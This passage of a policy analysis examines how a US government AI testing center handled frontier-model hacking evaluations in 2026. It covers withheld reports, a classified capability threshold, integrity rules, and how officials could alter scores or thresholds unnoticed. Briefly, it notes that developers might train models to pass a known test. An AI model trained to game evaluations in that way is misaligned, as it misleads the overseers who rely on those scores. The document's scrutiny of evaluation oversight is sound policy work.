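| NSA director given the threshold, June 2026 | Executive order | Move the threshold, but only in who decides it | No Commerce or NIST rule covers the NSA |
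| Center told to pause its reports, June 2026 | Unnamed sources | Withhold the report | NIST 2019 |
| GLM-5.2 assessment, July 2026 | Published evaluation | None | NIST 2019 |
| Framework kept private, August 2026 | Unnamed sources | Withhold, applied to the standard | No Commerce or NIST rule covers the White House |
| Staff report to the White House, fall 2026 | Unnamed sources | None | NIST 2019 and Commerce 2026 |

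No integrity complaint about any of these events is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that nobody complained, because NIST's last published count of complaints ends in September 2024, before most of these events, and the Commerce Department now collects its bureaus' complaint reports confidentially.

The red-teaming report is the clearest case for a complaint. NIST's 2024 order banned suppression and was in force when the report should have come out. The order also counted politically motivated influence as interference, so it could have covered a cautious manager as well as a political appointee. An investigator would still have needed to find out who decided to hold the report back and whether some other problem with it justified that decision.

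The June pause would be harder to challenge. NIST's 2019 order doesn't apply to Cairncross, because he works at the White House. It forbids NIST's managers to conceal valid research, but it permits interference needed to protect national security. A manager who followed Cairncross's instructions to hold back a finished report could rely on that exception. The dispute would then be about whether the report contained anything dangerous, and the people deciding that might not have access to the classified reasons for withholding it.

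Reporting to the White House does not break any integrity rule, but it could make several violations easier, because a White House official who asked for a softer summary would not be covered by NIST's rules or the Commerce Department's order of August 2026.

### Whether anyone changed a number

There is no public evidence that an official altered an AI risk score, margin of error or threshold in 2025 or 2026. The documented and reported events concern publication, priorities, staffing and reporting lines.

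How much comfort this offers depends on the kind of test. For the Chinese models, outsiders have published tables to examine, and they can run the same public benchmarks on models they download. They can also check whether the numbers agree with each other. GLM-5.2's 39.3% on the hacking puzzles corresponds to 112 of 285, and the usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 2.9 points

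which is the figure CAISI printed. This check would catch someone who carelessly changed one number in the table. It wouldn't catch a false count, because 107 of 285 would produce an equally consistent score and error. For that, a reviewer would need the logs or a new test.

Outsiders have nothing to compare for unpublished tests of American models. An official could also repeatedly change the classified hacking threshold without anyone outside the process knowing, because outsiders never saw the original.

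### The case for secrecy and the reply

Some secrecy is justified while a flaw remains unfixed, and criminals could use even a score alone to choose which model to try. Semafor argued that the government's testing is mainly useful for giving it a head start on new hacking abilities, for both attack and defense, and that the government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

The center may also need secrecy to get access to unreleased models. Developers provide them voluntarily, and the June order commits the government to protecting the developers' confidential information and intellectual property. If the center published every embarrassing result before a product launch, companies could stop cooperating, and the government would learn less.

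These arguments, and the risk that developers would train models to pass a known test, support temporarily hiding exploits, test questions and some results. They don't justify hiding who sets the threshold under the framework, what counts as "state-of-the-art", or whether officials have changed the criteria. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that some details should be classified but wanted targeted restrictions instead of a secret process. It warned that people would suspect favoritism when a model passed and political punishment when one failed.

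Critics with different aims objected to the private process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work", Nolan reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared that the process was effectively becoming a licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

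The GLM-5.2 assessment suggests that publishing evaluations in part is practical. It gave Mythos Preview's score for building software exploits, even though concern about Mythos had reportedly contributed to the pause five weeks earlier. It described the benchmark and the test conditions but included no working exploit. If officials considered that safe in July, they could probably publish similar tables for other models, perhaps after a delay.

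A secret threshold is also least protected against changes that make a dangerous model look acceptable. Suppose the classified threshold is 30%, an American model scores 32%, and an official raises the threshold to 35% before the NSA's director makes a decision. The developer would learn only that its model isn't covered, so it would have no reason to complain and might never know that the threshold had changed. If the official instead lowered the threshold to catch a model that scored 28%, the developer would have good reason to object and lawyers to help.
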